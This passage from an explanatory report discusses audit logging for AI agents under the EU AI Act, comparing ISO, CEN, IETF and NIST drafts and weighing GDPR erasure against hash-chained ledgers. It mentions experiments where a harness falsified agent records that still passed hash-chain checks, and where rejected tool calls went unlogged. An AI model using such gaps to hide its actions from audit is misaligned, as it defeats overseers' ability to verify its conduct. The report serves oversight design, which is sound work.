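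| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | The international bodies ISO and IEC | The European bodies CEN and CENELEC |
| Stage in early June 2026 | Final draft | Draft sent to national members for comment |
| Publication date in the European catalogue | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |

ISO and IEC members voted on an earlier draft of the international standard between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith stressed on 5 June that neither standard was final. If the date in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the catalogue entry for the European version of 24970, is right, companies will have less than six months between publication and the start of the duty for Annex III systems. The presumption of conformity would come later, once the Official Journal cites the European standard.

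*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technical association VDE, summarises the international draft clause by clause. Under the draft, logging covers routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. Error entries include the failed operation, any retries, the fallback and the recovery steps. Such entries would be useful for agents, because rejected tool calls were missing from SWE-agent's saved records in the Hearsay experiments.

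The draft also calls for secure storage, backups, and rules on who may read, write or delete logs. VDE's summary mentions no signatures, hash chains or outside checkpoints. The draft doesn't impose a fixed format, and its annex offers only a sample data structure, so an investigator with logs from two companies might have to convert one to the other's format before searching them together.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1, sets a more ambitious goal. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from a system's automatic logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose. This is a demanding standard for logs that the system itself generates, because a log can't prove that it includes every action, as the external emails example showed.

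The European draft also uses "integrity" in a wider sense than most writing on ledgers does. It borrows the definition "property of accuracy and completeness" from an information-security standard. A hash chain establishes neither, since it only reveals later changes. A vendor who meant integrity in the cryptographic sense could truthfully say that its chain protects it, but a buyer who had read the standard would take this to mean that the log is accurate and complete.

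Two other details in the draft would help investigators. An event can be an expected change that doesn't happen, so a missing approval could get its own entry. In the invented firm's records, the auditor had to infer it from a gap. Also, if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to arrange for logs to last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. For an agent that triages emergency calls, this might be much longer than six months. If the final text requires tamper evidence, that requirement would belong in the clause on log protection.

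### Internet drafts and NIST's controls

Several IETF drafts are more specific about agents, but none has legal force. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to work on it but has not approved it as a standard.

| Draft | What it asks for | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization (Kasselman and colleagues) | Seven fields in each audit record, and confirmations tied to a grant | Working-group draft |
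| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Hash-chained records, with the authorisation recorded before high-risk writes | Individual draft |
| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records (Birkholz and colleagues) | A signed record of a conversation, which can include reasoning | Its authors' proposal |

Sharif's draft would help an investigator more than the working-group draft, although only its author backs it. It provides more information about the order of events and about later changes to the record. The working-group draft has the most institutional support but doesn't require a record of an action's arguments, such as an email's recipient. A company could combine the two by putting the identity and grant from the working-group draft into the chained entries of Sharif's draft.

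Other proposals would apply SCITT, the IETF's design for public registries of signed statements, to agents' actions. An operator would sign a statement about an action and submit it to a registry. The registry would check the signature and its own admission rules, append the statement to its log and return a receipt. This would make it much harder to show different readers different histories. But the registry doesn't observe the action, so it would accept a false statement that passed those checks.

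The US standards agency NIST called for protected audit records long before agents built on language models existed. For federal systems where a breach would be most damaging, the baseline in its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires cryptography to protect the integrity of audit records and a copy on a physically separate system. The catalogue doesn't bind private companies, and the separate system may belong to the same organisation as the original. Even so, this general rule for government computers requires more protection against altered records than the EU's rule for high-risk AI does. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, which raised auditing and non-repudiation as questions to work on.

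### An applicant asks for erasure

A permanent record can conflict with data-protection law. The amended AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fully in force for logs, and the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when a company no longer needs the data.

Suppose the screening agent's ledger records "14:02:07, rejected the application of Jana Novak", and eight months later she asks the company to erase the entry. The GDPR lets the company refuse if a law obliges it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. During the first six months it could have cited Article 26, although data-protection law takes precedence over that article. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep logs. By month eight the company needs another reason, such as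 a discrimination claim. It can't cite the AI Act as a reason to preserve an unbroken chain, because the Act doesn't require a chain.

It can't claim that the technology makes erasure impossible, either. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected that excuse in its draft guidelines on blockchains, issued for consultation in April 2025. The board generally advises against storing personal data on a blockchain where doing so would conflict with data-protection principles.

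The company can erase the text of the entry without breaking the ledger, but it must keep the entry's hash. In a Merkle tree, the inclusion proof for a neighbouring entry uses that hash, so without it the company could no longer prove that the neighbouring entry was in the ledger.

So the company needs to know whether the remaining hash is still personal data. Under the GDPR, it is if anybody has means of identifying the person that they are reasonably likely to use. If the entry had a fixed format, a former employee with a list of the 1,000 applicants could hash every name with both outcomes and every second of the day. A laptop can compute those 1,000 × 2 × 86,400, or about 173 million, hashes within minutes. A match would reveal that the company had rejected Jana Novak and when. A hash like this should count as personal data, even though nobody can reverse the hash function.

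If the recorder had added a long random value to the entry before hashing it, and the company had destroyed every copy of that value along with the text, guessing would no longer work. There would then be a good argument that the hash is no longer personal data. The EU's Court of Justice supported the general approach in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, when it held that data with the names replaced aren't automatically personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people. But each case depends on its facts, and the company may hold other records that link the hash to the applicant.

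Whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasure is a similar question. With the Agent Flight Recorder, the company would have to destroy the epoch key as well as the entry's own key. The encrypted text would remain, but nobody could read it as long as the cipher is secure. Whether that is erasure depends partly on where the text is stored. The company can and should delete the encrypted text from its own server, but it can't delete it from a public ledger, where anyone could save a copy and wait for a forgotten backup of the key or a weakness in the cipher. Publishing only the root of a large batch of entries is safer, because a root contains no readable text and anyone trying to guess an entry from it would also need to know or guess everything else in the batch.

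### Whether tamper evidence should be compulsory

One argument for requiring tamper-evident logs is that a voluntary scheme attracts the companies that need it least. A company that expects to edit its logs after an accident has no reason to sign them or to give anyone a checkpoint. The protection also has to be in place before a dispute begins, because a later checkpoint can't show whether the log had already been changed. Honest companies would benefit too, because they could show a regulator that their log was unchanged.

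Recorders like the Agent Flight Recorder barely slow an agent down, so computing overhead is a weak objection. Staff time is a larger burden, because somebody has to look after the keys, replace stolen ones and explain every broken chain, including those caused by a crash. The European Union postponed the existing duties partly because compliance proved more burdensome than expected, and another requirement would burden small companies most.

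Surveillance is a more serious concern. A log of what an office agent does also shows which employee asked for what, and when. The Act requires employers to inform workers before they use a high-risk system at work, but this doesn't limit what a manager can later read in the log. The same log would attract intruders, because it collects CVs, invoices and sometimes passwords from many systems in one place. The logs from the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, contained credentials.

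However, these objections are mostly to detailed logs and long storage, and the AI Act already requires logs. A rule on tamper evidence could leave the logs' contents and storage period unchanged. It might require only that the deployer of a high-risk system send a short daily checkpoint to a regulator or another outside party. If the log entries included random values, the recipient would learn how busy the system was but nothing about the people in the log.

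Even a rule that is cheap to comply with could do harm if regulators took a valid chain as proof of a complete log. The hash chains in the Hearsay experiments verified even when the harness had falsified the record. A regulator that can add only a few requirements might achieve more by requiring deployers to keep a second record outside the harness and compare the two regularly. The mail server's log could be the second record of the rejections the screening agent sent. The agent's reads of CVs and websites would be harder to check, and an investigation into an unfair rejection would probably begin with them.
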